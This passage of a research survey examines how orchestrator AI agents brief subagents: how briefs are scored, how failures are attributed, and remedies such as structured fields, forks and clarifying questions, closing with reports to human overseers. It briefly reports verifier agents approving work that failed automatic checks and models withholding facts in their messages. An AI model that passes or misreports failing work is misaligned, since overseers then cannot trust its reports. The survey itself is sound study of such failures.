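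| Score the final result | The finished work | Pass or fail | Building an automatic check | The brief with everything else that affects the work |

### Scoring the text

Once someone has listed the facts a subagent needs, checking a brief for them takes almost no effort and doesn't require running a subagent. Sun, Ren and colleagues did this with the fragments in PerspectiveGap. Liu could check every statement in a note because the rules of the invented worlds were known. On real jobs, people can disagree about what belongs on the list.

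*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies a text score to agents that depend on one another for information. A Planner reads the full requirements but can't edit anything, an Executor edits the files without access to the full requirements, and a Verifier approves or rejects the result. The operating system enforces these limits. The benchmark, not the Planner, gives the Executor a short file called a brief, so the Planner's messages are the closest equivalent to an orchestrator's brief.

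In 792 runs of 15 tasks, the Planner's messages contained an average of 79 percent of the critical terms in the requirements, but only 24 percent appeared in the Executor's commands and their output. The Executor may have used more, because a program can obey a rule without repeating its words, and Kim and colleagues treat the 24 percent as a lower bound. Counting matching terms is therefore a better measure of what a writer passed on than of what a reader used.

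Checking whether an orchestrator's additions to a brief are correct is more useful than counting them. Stojanovska and colleagues found that GPT-5 added a medium, such as "novel", to as many as 98 percent of its briefs about older books, and most of those additions were correct.

A score based on a brief's text also has to distinguish whether the brief includes a requirement from whether it presents that requirement as binding. Sun, Wang and colleagues scored separately whether a note contained all parts of a requirement and whether it still prohibited the action. To check their scoring, they gave 240 notes to five model judges who didn't know which condition had produced each note or what the executor had done.

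### Judges that know too much

A language model is a useful judge of briefs because it can recognize a paraphrase that a text search would miss. But a judge that has read the orchestrator's whole conversation can tell which bug "the log-out bug" means, so it may rate the brief as clear even though the brief doesn't identify the bug.

*Seeing Is Not Sharing* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2026) found a similar effect in models that overheard conversations. The study used 128 recorded dialogues in which one person guides another along a route and their maps differ slightly. One map might show two parked vans and the other only one. For 13,077 phrases such as "the parked van", a model judged whether both people had the same thing in mind.

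Given only the dialogue, Qwen3-VL-8B recognized 68 percent of the cases in which the speakers didn't agree. When it could also see both maps, it recognized only 52 percent of them, while its accuracy on cases of real agreement rose from 59 to 82 percent. The maps therefore mainly made the model more likely to assume agreement. Written descriptions of the maps had much the same effect, but blank images made the model more cautious.

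Not every model showed this effect. Qwen3-VL-4B became less inclined to assume agreement when given the maps, and all five models in the study were small. Extra material can also make a judge too harsh. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge checking summaries for errors received an acceptable summary for comparison. It marked correct sentences as unsupported because the comparison summary didn't mention them.

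It is safer to give the judge the brief and the list of needed facts, but not the conversation. Researchers can also measure the bias directly by having the same judge rate some briefs with the conversation and some without it.

### Tracing a failure

A text search was enough to trace field names in *AppSci-Bench*, but for most facts someone has to read the records.

Work on failure attribution addresses the broader problem of finding the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) assembled 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. They call a mistake decisive if correcting it would turn the failure into a success, and they blame the earliest decisive mistake in a run.

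Suppose a brief omits the ban on changing the public interface, and the subagent renames a public function. Correcting either the brief or the rename would save the run, so this rule attributes the failure to the brief, which came first. But if a poor plan came before the brief, and correcting the plan would also save the run, the rule would attribute the failure to the plan, and the omission would not be counted.

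Three experts spent 84 hours on the annotations, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were uncertain about 15 to 30 percent of their labels. The researchers then had GPT-4o annotate the failures in three ways. The accuracy figures below are averages over automatically generated and hand-built systems, with and without the correct final answer available. The token counts are for the hand-built system only.

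| How GPT-4o read the record | Right agent | Right step | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 21% | 12% | none |
| All at once | 54% | 9% | 17,106 |
| By repeatedly choosing the half with the mistake | 41% | 14% | 34,659 |
| One step at a time | 32% | 14% | 87,720 |

GPT-4o identified the agent that made the decisive mistake much more often than chance, but even its best method barely beat chance at identifying the step where the mistake occurred. On the longest records, its accuracy on steps fell almost to zero. The methods did better when their results were totaled over many runs. In the hand-built system, all three correctly identified the agent that made decisive mistakes most often, so even rough attributions could help a developer decide where to look.

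GPT-4o is an old model, and newer methods do better. On its own test set, *ASCon* (2026), a system designed for failure attribution, found the right agent 82 percent of the time and the right step 64 percent. But even a correct answer, such as "the orchestrator, step 7", doesn't show whether the orchestrator left out a fact or planned badly.

### Replaying the subagent

*ReplayRCA* (2026) tests a diagnosis of a failed run by replaying the run with a changed action. A model reads the failed run, names one step and proposes a different action. The software resets the environment to just before that step, carries out the new action and lets the agent continue alone. It repeats this several times, and the score is the share of replays that succeed. The diagnosing model can't send the agent instructions, so the test doesn't cover changes to briefs.

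To test a brief, a researcher would keep the starting state fixed and change only the text:

effect of a fact = success rate with the fact added − success rate with the original brief

Sun, Wang and colleagues used this kind of replay to show that restoring an omitted requirement stopped the forbidden actions. The advantage of replay over tracing is that researchers can see from the subagent's behavior whether the omission mattered, instead of relying on an annotator's opinion.

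This method requires many runs. Suppose a subagent succeeds in 3 of 10 runs with the original log-out brief and in 8 of 10 when the brief includes the interface ban. The success rate in this invented example rises by 50 percentage points, but a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time if the ban had no effect. Testing six missing facts with 30 runs each, plus 30 runs of the original brief, would take 210 runs.

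A restored fact may also have more effect than it would in an ordinary brief if the researcher puts it somewhere conspicuous, such as the last line. Adding an irrelevant sentence in the same place would control for this. Facts can depend on one another. If a brief omits both the identity of the bug and the interface ban, restoring either fact alone may change nothing. Starting with a complete brief and removing one fact at a time avoids that problem, though it can miss facts that the rest of the brief makes redundant.

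### Comparing the brief with full context

When nobody has a list of the facts a subagent needs, researchers can give one subagent the brief and an identical subagent the orchestrator's whole history, then compare the results. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) did this on 739 invented tasks in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*. In some tasks, the previous agent has already updated a customer's address, and the next agent must not update it again.

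GPT-5 did the first part of each task, and GPT-4.1 wrote a structured summary of that work. Six models then continued from the summary, from an equally long extract of the latest messages, or from the full history. A model passed a task only if it met every criterion.

| Model that continued the work | Latest messages | Summary | Full history | Share of the gap closed by the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
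| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | 52.1% | 57.9% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 41.1% | 50.2% | 52.1% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35.0% | 47.2% | 55.3% | 60% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 36.7% | 47.2% | 51.6% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 30.7% | 42.9% | 53.9% | 53% |
| Kimi K2 | 27.5% | 36.5% | 42.2% | 61% |

The last column is the gain from using the summary divided by the gain from using the full history. Kim and colleagues use a similar ratio to compare teams with two single agents, one that has all the requirements and one that doesn't. They leave out tasks where the two agents score within 5 points of each other, because dividing by such a small gap would give meaningless results.

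Full history is an imperfect standard because a long history can distract the reader, so a brief can match it while omitting something important. GPT-5.4 helped write and screen the tasks in the table, which may have given it an advantage.

### Scoring only the result

Most benchmarks of delegation score the finished work, sometimes along with the orchestrator's choice of subagent. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let 11 models hand parts of their tasks to one another. The receiving model saw only its own system prompt and the brief the orchestrator wrote. The benchmark scored the results, the cost and whether the orchestrator had picked the model with the best record on the relevant skill, but it didn't score the brief.

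Orchestrators that knew only the other models' names picked the best one 14.2 percent of the time. They did so 29.5 percent of the time when they could look up a profile of each model, and 7.5 percent when the system prompt included a profile that a person had compiled from public sources. Average quality barely changed over 23,375 task runs. Gao and colleagues conclude that a quality score alone would not show these differences in delegation.

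The results may also be flat because the models seldom delegated. When given only names, they delegated between 0.02 and 0.41 times per task, depending on the type of task, so better choices could have changed few results. The researchers estimate that perfect delegation would raise success by 15 to 31 points. This estimate assumes that the best model takes over the entire task and performs as well as it did in earlier tests, so it leaves out any loss from a poor brief.

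*MS-Eval* compares each orchestrator's delegations with a plan that its researchers wrote for each of 166 office and research tasks. In 77 of them, the plan is not to delegate at all. A language model labels the job each subagent received, which requires reading the assignment, but nobody scores whether the brief contained the necessary facts. The overall score is

MSQ = match with the plan × average benefit over a single agent

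The benefit covers success, speed and cost, and 50 percent means no advantage over a single agent. An orchestrator that matched every plan but had no such advantage would therefore score 50 percent, so the best ordinary result, 24.6 percent for GLM-5.3, is less poor than it looks. GPT-5.6 Sol delegated in 93.5 percent of the tasks that didn't call for delegation, and Kimi K3 failed to delegate in about half of the tasks that did.

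When DeepSeek-V4-Flash received the researchers' plans, its match with them rose to 92.5 percent, but it succeeded only about as often as a single agent. Choosing the right subagents therefore wasn't enough to improve the work. Poor briefs could be one reason, but the benchmark can't show that. The delegation setup beat the single agent in 625 cases, but in 305 of them the orchestrator did all the work itself, so the better results in those cases had nothing to do with a brief.

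In *TeamBench*, teams scored only 0.5 points higher than a single agent on average, a difference that could be chance. They gained 15.7 points on the tasks hardest for a single agent and lost 7 to 10 points on the easier ones. Verifiers approved 49 percent of the work that failed the automatic check. A run can therefore fail because of a mistake at the end even when the Planner's message was useful.

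Small scoring details can affect pass rates as much as teamwork does. *Global Coherence* (2026) reanalyzed some of these runs and found that teams passed 35.4 percent of the time, compared with 15.9 percent for a single agent with all the requirements. Most of the gap arose because single agents often omitted the final sign-off. When the reanalysis ignored that omission, the rates were 36.0 and 31.1 percent, which are not significantly different. Removing the Planner lowered the pass rate by 11 to 14 points, so its messages had some value, but this comparison doesn't show whether better messages would have helped more.

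| Work | What it scores | Does it assess the brief? |
|---|---|---|
| *MS-Eval* | When to delegate, to which kind of subagent, and the benefit | Only to label the job |
| *DecisionBench* | Choice of model, quality, cost and time | No |
| *TeamBench* | Results and the contribution of each role | In a separate analysis of 15 tasks |
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues | The agent and step that caused a failure | The messages are in the record, but the score doesn't cover their content |

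### Asking the orchestrator to predict

An orchestrator may know that its brief is thin and expect the subagent to investigate, or it may believe that the brief is complete. None of the five methods can tell these apart. A direct test would have it predict what its reader will understand:

1. The orchestrator writes a brief after working on a job.
2. Someone else writes probe questions about facts the subagent needs, such as "May you change the public interface?" The orchestrator doesn't see them until the brief is finished.
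3. For each question, the orchestrator predicts whether a fresh reader of the brief will answer correctly.
4. A fresh instance answers from the brief alone, and "The brief doesn't say" is one of its options.

calibration gap = share of correct answers predicted − share of correct answers given

In an invented example, the orchestrator predicts that the reader will answer 18 of 20 probe questions correctly, or 90 percent. The reader answers 13 correctly, or 65 percent, which is 25 percentage points lower than predicted. With only 20 questions, the reader's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43 to 82 percent. Testing many briefs would narrow this range.

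The individual predictions matter as well. Suppose the orchestrator expected correct answers to six of the seven questions the reader got wrong. Those six questions would identify facts the orchestrator wrongly thought it had conveyed. An average can hide such errors. Li, Gatt and Poesio found that Qwen3-VL-8B, when given both maps, judged that people agreed in 72.7 percent of cases, very close to the true rate of 72.1 percent, but missed nearly half of the disagreements.

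Three controls would make the result easier to interpret. A reader with no brief would show how many questions general knowledge can answer. A predictor that saw the orchestrator's context but didn't write the brief would help separate the effect of knowing the facts from the effect of writing the message, as Keysar and Henly's overhearers did. A reader with access to the project's files would show which gaps a real subagent could fill on its own.

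No published study appears to have run this test on an orchestrator's briefs. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (Stöpler, Asadli et al., 2025) trained a speaker model according to whether a listener could answer questions after reading its message, but the speaker made no predictions. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) calibrated the probabilities that models send one another about the answer to a task, which is different from predicting what a reader will understand. The evidence that orchestrators overestimate their subagents' knowledge is therefore still indirect and comes from the messages they write.

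### Separating the writer from the reader

Every method that tests a brief by running a subagent also measures that subagent's ability. In the experiment by Li, Maeda and colleagues, all six models received the same summaries, but their pass rates ranged from 36.5 to 52.1 percent. Someone who tested the summaries only on Kimi K2 would rate them much lower than someone who used GPT-5.4. A weak subagent may overlook a fact, misunderstand it or fail at the task itself, and each makes a good brief look bad.

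A strong subagent can hide gaps in a brief by working out the missing information. *Handoff Debt* (2026), a study of coding agents that take over unfinished work, found that missing context mainly made some agents work harder but caused others to fail. Researchers should therefore record how many steps a subagent takes as well as whether it succeeds.

*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) compares an orchestrator that reads a set of records itself with one that sends a subagent to read them. One control gives the subagent the same prompt the orchestrator gets when it reads alone, which removes differences in wording. Another uses the same model in both roles, which removes differences in ability. In *The Handoff Tax* (2026), either the outgoing or the incoming model summarizes the work, and which one did better varied by model family.

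Kim and colleagues tried all 27 ways of assigning three models to the roles of Planner, Executor and Verifier. Changing the Planner made no detectable difference. The three models may have written equally useful messages, but the test had only 25 tasks, and the ranking of the combinations changed considerably from one set of runs to the next.

A fuller design would start from saved orchestrator contexts. Each writer would produce a brief from every context, and each reader would then carry out every brief several times. These invented success rates show why the crossing matters:

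| Source of the brief | Strong reader | Weak reader |
|---|---|---|
| Writer A | 80% | 50% |
| Writer B | 70% | 40% |
| Checked brief with every needed fact | 85% | 55% |
| The bare task | 45% | 15% |

Writer A's briefs are 10 points better than Writer B's with either reader. But if A had been tested only with the weak reader and B only with the strong one, B would have appeared 20 points better. The checked brief shows how much room A has to improve, and the bare task shows how much the readers can do without help. With four writers, four readers, 30 contexts and five runs per brief, the main comparison would need only 120 briefs but 2,400 subagent runs.

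The same setup can test audience design, or whether writers fit their briefs to their readers. The researcher tells each writer which reader will get the brief, then swaps some of the briefs between readers. If writers do fit their briefs to their readers, a weak reader should do better with a brief meant for it than with one the same writer meant for a strong reader. If the swap makes no difference, the writer either ignored the description of the reader or made changes that didn't help.

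## What improves a brief

### A form with required fields

Most advice on briefing subagents is a list of things to include. *Brief a subagent like a stranger*, from an independent guide to Claude Code, lists the goal, the context, the constraints and the shape of the response. It gives "Fix the auth bug" as an example of a brief that leads to shallow work. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* adds a clear scope and a description of what the subagent should return, such as a summary or specific findings.

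Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* has a fuller list for a slightly different job, in which a model summarizes a long conversation so that a new context can continue the work. The summary should keep:

- problems and how the model dealt with them
- options it tried or set aside, and why
- the exact terms of every constraint
- the current state of the work
- open questions
- names, numbers and other details that would be hard to reconstruct

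Anthropic also recommends staying close to the user's own words and condensing the model's reasoning to its conclusions.

Here is the log-out brief with seven fields drawn from this advice. It comes to fewer than 100 words.

| Field | Entry | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Find out why users lose their sessions at random, and fix it. | The subagent repairs the log-out button |
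| Reason | Customers lose half-filled forms when it happens. | It logs people back in automatically, but the forms are still lost |
| Known facts | Run the tests with make test. I suspect the token renewal code but have not tested it. | It spends time looking for a starting point |
| Ruled-out options | The cookie code works in Firefox. I have not tested other browsers. | It repeats the Firefox test, or never tries another browser |
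| Constraints | Do not change the public interface. This comes from the user. | The fix breaks other programs |
| Output | Report the cause, your evidence, the files you changed and anything you could not check. | It reports only "I fixed the log-out bug" |
| Stopping rule | If the fix requires an interface change, do not make it. Report back. | It has to choose between the goal and the ban |

Fields in a brief help because an empty one is easy to notice. Software could refuse to start a subagent until every field had an entry, but it couldn't check whether the entries were true. For example, an orchestrator that has forgotten the interface ban can still write "none" under constraints. An orchestrator with no constraints to report might invent some, so "none that I know of" has to be an acceptable answer.

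The evidence that fields improve a brief is indirect. In the office tasks of Sun, Wang and colleagues, no executor took a forbidden action when the shortened notes kept a format for the parts of a requirement, but the experiment covered one kind of requirement, not a whole brief. On PerspectiveGap, small models did no better when they first listed what each subagent needed.

Not every brief needs every field. The programmer Simon Willison asked Claude Code for darker highlighting of changed text in a blog's comparison page, and later published the brief it wrote for an Explore subagent. The brief named four kinds of code to find, three directories and five search words, but didn't mention the new highlighting. That omission hardly matters when the job is to find existing code, though a subagent that had to change the code would have needed to know about the highlighting.

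Longer instructions aren't always better. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that Anthropic removed over 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. A system prompt is mostly general guidance, which a stronger model may no longer need. But a stronger model still can't know what a particular user has forbidden, so the result supports cutting advice from a brief more than it supports cutting facts.

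In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Garg (2026) arrived at a similar rule after examining a troubled Claude Code session. Before adding a standing instruction, Garg asks whether a reasonably competent orchestrator would decide correctly if it knew one missing fact. If so, Garg adds the fact instead of a procedure.

### Giving the subagent everything

An orchestrator that shares its whole context doesn't have to judge what the subagent needs. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (jxnl.co, 2025) draws on a session with Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. The article argues against splitting up coding work because critical information gets lost when agents pass context to one another, as in a game of telephone. It argues that a single agent with well-managed context can often outperform several.

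The example is a clone of the game Flappy Bird. If one subagent draws the background and another draws the bird, they may choose clashing styles. A better brief might not prevent this, because nobody had settled the style when the orchestrator wrote the briefs. Forking wouldn't reliably prevent it either, because two forks share everything up to the split but neither sees what the other decides afterward. The argument therefore supports keeping closely connected work with one agent more strongly than it supports forking.

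A fork does solve the simpler problem of facts that the orchestrator has but leaves out of the brief. It is also cheaper than it sounds. Anthropic says a fork's first request reuses the parent's prompt cache, which stores the processing of text the model has already read. For Claude Fable 5.1, cached tokens cost $0.25 per million to read, or 2.5 percent of the normal input price, so reading a 200,000-token history costs 5 cents instead of $2.

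However, the model rereads that history with every request. Over 40 requests, the inherited history alone adds about $2 to the cost of a fork, while rereading a 500-token brief adds half a cent to the cost of a fresh subagent. The fresh subagent still costs more if it has to redo an hour's work.

Another objection to forks is that a long history distracts the reader. *AOrchestra*'s test with questions from GAIA is often relevant here, but its evidence is thin. The paper prints average scores of 86, 84 and 96 percent, which don't match its own scores by difficulty level. Those correspond to the following counts:

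| What the subagent received | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the task instruction | 17 of 19 | 22 of 27 | 3 of 4 | 42 of 50 |
| The orchestrator's whole context | 18 of 19 | 21 of 27 | 3 of 4 | 42 of 50 |
| Context the orchestrator selected | 19 of 19 | 24 of 27 | 3 of 4 | 46 of 50 |

A lead of four questions could easily be due to chance. In the takeover tests by Li, Maeda and colleagues, all six models scored 2 to 11 points higher with the full history than with a summary. Distraction is therefore a weak general reason to avoid forks, though it may matter more in very long sessions.

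The case for using a fresh subagent instead of a fork is stronger when the subagent shouldn't see part of the conversation. Anthropic recommends a fresh subagent for reviewing code because it doesn't know what the first agent assumed or which approaches that agent rejected. A fork would inherit that knowledge, along with any private tests or confidential facts in the conversation. A fork also runs on the same model as its parent, so an orchestrator can't use one to pass simple work to a cheaper model.

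### Passing on sources instead of summaries

An orchestrator can often attach the user's message, an error log or a file path instead of describing them. This avoids many of the errors that models introduce when they rewrite material. If the brief about *The Night We Met* had only quoted the user, the orchestrator could not have added that it was a song, though the subagent might still have guessed wrong.

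Anthropic gives related advice for web searches at low reasoning effort. If a question is mainly about a name the model doesn't confidently recognize, the model should search first, and at least one query should include the name exactly as the user wrote it.

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, show that even an accurate judgment can be a poor substitute for the facts behind it. Suppose a connector comes in two equally likely types, and one agent knows which type a customer ordered while another knows which type the company delivered. Each agent can truthfully say only that there is a 50 percent chance of a match, so they learn nothing by exchanging these estimates. They can find out whether the delivery matches the order by telling each other the connector types.

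They call this a failure of sufficiency, meaning that the form of the message can't carry the information the decision needs. They measure the loss as

reporting loss = uncertainty left after the agents share their probabilities − uncertainty left after they share all their evidence

In the connector example, the loss is 1 bit, which is the entire answer. In a harder version, agents also had to compare capacities and temperature ratings. A model given the underlying facts answered all 60 cases correctly. Combining the agents' probability estimates gave only 44 correct answers, although the two main models' estimates were exactly right.

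The log-out bug could go unnoticed in the same way. If two servers' clocks have drifted apart, the timestamps in each server's log look normal on their own. An orchestrator that has read one log and writes "the timestamps look fine" is being accurate, but a subagent reading the other log needs the actual timestamps from the first to discover the drift.

Judgments are sometimes enough without the evidence behind them. When three agents each had an independent reading from an unreliable sensor, Chu and Shen could recover the best possible prediction from the agents' probabilities, provided that they counted shared evidence only once. A subagent could similarly combine the results of several independent tests without seeing every test log.

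Garg uses this remedy for skills, which are files of reusable instructions that a subagent doesn't inherit from the main conversation. The orchestrator names the skills that apply to a task and points the subagent to the files instead of pasting their contents into the brief. The subagent gets the current version, but only if it opens the file. For a short rule such as the interface ban, quoting the exact words in the brief is safer than giving a path.

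### Going back to a subagent that already knows

An orchestrator has less to explain in a brief if the subagent did the previous part of the job. Claude can resume most finished subagents by sending them a message, but not the built-in Explore and Plan subagents. A resumed subagent keeps its full history, including its tool calls, their results and its reasoning.

In Garg's session, two of the four subagents worked on different tasks in the same part of a program, and each had to learn the same architecture and testing conventions before it could begin. Garg concluded that tasks requiring the same understanding of the code should usually stay together. An orchestrator can avoid this repeated learning by giving both tasks to one subagent, or by resuming the subagent that did the first task when the second is ready.

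This case rests on a single session, and Garg didn't measure how many tokens the duplicated reading used. Resuming also has drawbacks:

- The subagent knows nothing that the orchestrator learned in the meantime, so even a short follow-up has to include new decisions and changes to the files.
- It keeps its earlier mistakes. If it wrongly ruled out the session store, it may not look there again.
- It can't independently review its own repair.

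The orchestrator also has to remember what each subagent has seen. If it resumes just one subagent, remembering may be easier than describing everything from the start. If it resumes several, it could confuse what it told one with what it told another, as people do in the phone calls Horton and Gerrig discuss.

### Letting the subagent ask

A subagent that can ask questions doesn't depend on the orchestrator to anticipate everything it needs. Chu and Shen measured the benefit with a lookup task. One agent has an error code, and another has a repair manual that lists whether the machine needs service for each of 16 or 64 codes. The agent with the manual doesn't know which code the first agent has.

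The difficulty here is finding and sending the relevant facts. If an agent has a manual of 64 one-bit entries and doesn't know the question, it must send about 64 bits to make sure its message contains the answer. If it receives the question first, 6 bits are enough to identify the entry and 1 bit is enough to answer.

The researchers limited messages to 64 tokens in total and tested Qwen3.5 models of two sizes. A final model instance read the messages that arrived and gave the answer.

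| How the agents communicated | Qwen 9B | Qwen 27B |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed program sent as many entries as would fit | 74 of 100 | 74 of 100 |
| A model chose which entries to send | 66 of 100 | 69 of 100 |
| The agent with the code asked first | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

Guessing would get about half the answers right. When everyone could see the code from the start, the fixed program also led to 100 correct answers, so its mistakes came from not knowing the question.

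To isolate the value of asking, Chu and Shen compared prediction losses, which are higher when a model gives the right answer a lower probability:

benefit of asking = (loss without asking − loss with asking, when the code is hidden) − (the same difference, when everyone sees the code)

For the larger model this was 0.484 on a scale where a coin-flip guess has a loss of 0.693.

The advantage disappeared when the researchers shortened the manual by writing its yes-or-no entries as hexadecimal digits, each of which stands for four entries. A complete 64-entry manual and the code then took at most 33 tokens, and the larger model answered all 50 sampled cases correctly without a question. Asking is therefore most useful when there are too many possible questions to answer in advance. An orchestrator that can foresee the few facts a subagent will probably need should include them in the brief.

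### Complete messages that still fail

Chu and Shen use "utilization" for whether the reader correctly uses what it receives. They encoded a 1,024-entry manual, which fit within a larger limit of 256 tokens. The larger Qwen model received every entry and the code, but answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly. With the same prompts and eight times as much room for reasoning, it answered all 25 correctly. When a question came first, it had answered all 25 correctly with only a short reply.

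A brief can contain every fact the subagent needs in a form that is too hard to use. An orchestrator that pastes in a dense log may technically meet the requirement to share known facts, but the subagent still faces a difficult search for the relevant ones.

Limits on length can cause the opposite problem, where a message leaves out facts the recipient needs. In the order-matching task, under one procedure, the first agent was advised to send at most two facts, although its three relevant facts would have fit. The order's temperature requirement was missing from 46 of 60 exchanges with the smaller model and 40 with the larger one. Every wrong answer came from an exchange that lacked a needed fact, and the models got the same cases right when they had all the facts. An orchestrator told to keep its briefs very short could similarly drop a constraint.

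Asking questions first shortens the messages between agents but takes more computation. In the 64-token lookup test, the larger model's agents exchanged 28 tokens per case when they asked first, compared with 61 when the program sent entries. But asking used about 12,200 tokens of processing instead of 4,700, because it required three model calls instead of one. With 1,024 entries, asking used about eight times as much processing as sending the complete encoded manual.

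Roughly, a subagent should ask rather than guess when *q* × *W* is greater than *C*, where *q* is the chance that it would guess wrong, *W* is the number of tokens a wrong guess would waste and *C* is the number a question would use. If a wrong repair wastes 20,000 tokens and a question uses 5,000, asking is worthwhile when the chance of a wrong guess exceeds 25 percent. A question about permission to change the interface would be worthwhile at a much lower chance, because the damage could go far beyond wasted tokens.

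### Whether subagents ask when they should

Being able to ask for information helps a model little if it doesn't ask. Chu and Shen also tested Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model, on 50 lookups. In 32 of them, the code never reached the agent with the manual, nearly always because the agent with the code sent an empty message. Gemma answered 35 of the 50 correctly with this procedure, slightly fewer than the 37 it got right when the program just sent entries. It answered correctly in all 16 lookups where both the code and the matching entry arrived.

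Qwen 9B omitted the code much less often. But when the code was missing, the model that gave the final answer rarely showed doubt. All 18 of its errors in two procedures that relied on exchanges came in these cases, and in 17 it assigned its answer a probability of 100 percent. Qwen 27B always sent the code. These are small models in an artificial task, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current frontier models.

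Asking is also easier in the lookup task than it is for many subagents, because the agent knows that it has a code and needs the matching entry. A subagent that has never heard of the interface ban wouldn't know to ask about it. It might ask which log-out bug the orchestrator means, since the phrase is visibly vague, but it may see no need to ask permission for an ordinary change to a function. Letting subagents ask questions is therefore a good way to resolve ambiguity, but it does little to reveal omissions that leave no trace in the brief.

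Instructions can also discourage questions. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) tells users that Claude has to make its best guess about anything they leave unspecified. For long unattended tasks, Anthropic suggests telling the model that the user isn't watching and can't answer questions, but warns that this can make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests. A developer who puts the same text in every subagent's prompt may get fewer useful questions as well as fewer needless interruptions.

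One compromise in Anthropic's guidance is for the model to first finish everything that doesn't depend on the answer. It then states the assumption it made or, if a wrong guess would be unsafe or make the work useless, ends with a question. This suits subagents that Claude can resume. For example, a subagent could report that it has found the fault but the simplest repair changes a public function, and ask whether that is allowed. The orchestrator can answer in a sentence, and the subagent continues with what it has already learned.

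### Training orchestrators to delegate

These remedies all change the system around an orchestrator or its instructions. *AOrchestra* also tested whether training could improve the orchestrator itself. The researchers recorded 2,000 examples of Gemini 3 Flash dividing and delegating tasks, then trained Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, to imitate them. Gemini 3 Flash served as the subagent.

| Version of the orchestrator | Correct on GAIA's 165 questions | Average cost per question |
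|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 57.0% | $0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 68.5% | $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | $0.79 |

The gain of 19 questions shows that a small model can learn to delegate better, but not how much its briefs improved, because the training also covered dividing tasks and choosing tools. The trained model also made 56 percent more attempts, so some of the gain may have come from persistence. The training objective was to reproduce Gemini's actions, so it would reward copying an omission as much as copying a useful detail.

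*AOrchestra* also used results more directly, without changing a model's weights. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read records of past runs, including their success and cost, and revised the orchestrator's instructions over five rounds. Accuracy rose from 72.1 to 75.2 percent, a gain of five questions, and the average cost fell from 70 to 57 cents. The aim was to choose better among subagent models, so this isn't direct evidence about briefs either.

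*RobotUse* (Lee, Baek and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to robots. A main agent gives a subagent a goal, constraints and context, and the subagent carries out the physical steps and reports back. Between attempts, another model reads the instructions and reports, then revises a shared playbook. Among other things, the playbook records what context a particular kind of delegation needs.

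Revising the playbook based on subagents' reports comes closer to learning from bad briefs. If a subagent reports that it couldn't tell which of two boxes to move, advice to specify the box could be added to the playbook. But the model that revises the playbook has only the subagent's reports to go on, so it can miss problems the subagent didn't notice. *RobotUse* completed 45 percent of simulated tasks, compared with 38 percent for the best competing agent that wrote code to control the robot. Because the systems differed in many ways, this comparison doesn't show how much the playbook's advice on context contributed.

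Training models to share information doesn't necessarily stop them from omitting facts. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, such training barely changed how often small models withheld facts.

### Whether other subagents could follow the briefs

An orchestrator trained with a single subagent could learn habits that work only with that one. If the subagent always runs the tests without being told, the orchestrator has no incentive to mention them. If the subagent always treats "keep the interface stable" as a strict ban on changing it, the orchestrator never learns to write "do not change it". The two could also develop a shorthand, like "the firecracker bird", that another subagent wouldn't understand.

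*AOrchestra* doesn't show whether this happens, because its trained Qwen model worked only with Gemini 3 Flash subagents and its training examples also came from Gemini. The model learned by imitating readable briefs, so it had little reason to invent a private code, but it could still have learned to leave out whatever Gemini doesn't need.

The researchers tried different subagents with an untrained Gemini orchestrator. It answered 80 percent of GAIA questions correctly with Gemini subagents, 68 percent with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 61 percent with Claude Haiku 4.5. Each combination did better than the same subagent model working alone in any of the three other systems they tested on GAIA, but the gain was much smaller for DeepSeek and Haiku than for Gemini. Gemini may have been the strongest subagent, or it may have been better at following briefs written by another copy of itself.

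To test whether an orchestrator's training in writing briefs helps with new subagents, researchers could train one orchestrator with a single subagent model and another with several, then test both with models that neither had worked with. They would also need to test the original orchestrator, from before the training, with those models, since a new subagent may do worse for reasons unrelated to the brief. If the orchestrator trained with one subagent model improved only with that model, it would have learned that model's habits more than what a new subagent needs to know.

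## Whether briefings to human overseers fail in the same way

Agents also report to people, who may have to approve a risky step or check the finished work and often know little about the job beyond what the agent tells them. Models misjudge what these readers know, and some of the errors resemble those in briefs for subagents, such as private shorthand and references to work the reader never saw.

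It is less clear that a single weakness causes failures in briefings to both subagents and human overseers. The two experiments that compare audiences directly used picture matching and requests for private data, not approval requests. The evidence on real reports to people comes mainly from studies of code descriptions and Anthropic's accounts of its own models, and the rest is inference from results on subagents.

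### What a person knows that a subagent doesn't

The user who asked for the log-out repair knows some things that a fresh subagent doesn't, such as which bug they meant and that they banned changes to the public interface. But they don't know what the agent has learned since they asked.

A subagent can make up for an incomplete brief by opening the files and running the tests. A person could do the same but often doesn't have time. According to Willison's notes on a video about Claude Code, Claude's Slack integration now lands 65 percent of the Claude Code team's product engineering changes. The team still reviews critical changes by hand but increasingly relies on automated review for the outer layers of the product.

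Human overseers should be easier to brief than subagents, because they can usually ask questions and because chat training prepares models to write for people. But an overseer who returns after three hours of unattended work has seen almost none of it, unlike an ordinary chat user. They are in much the same position as a new subagent, even though the model still addresses them as the user. If chat training is part of the problem, models' reports after long unattended runs should be worse than what they write in ordinary conversation.

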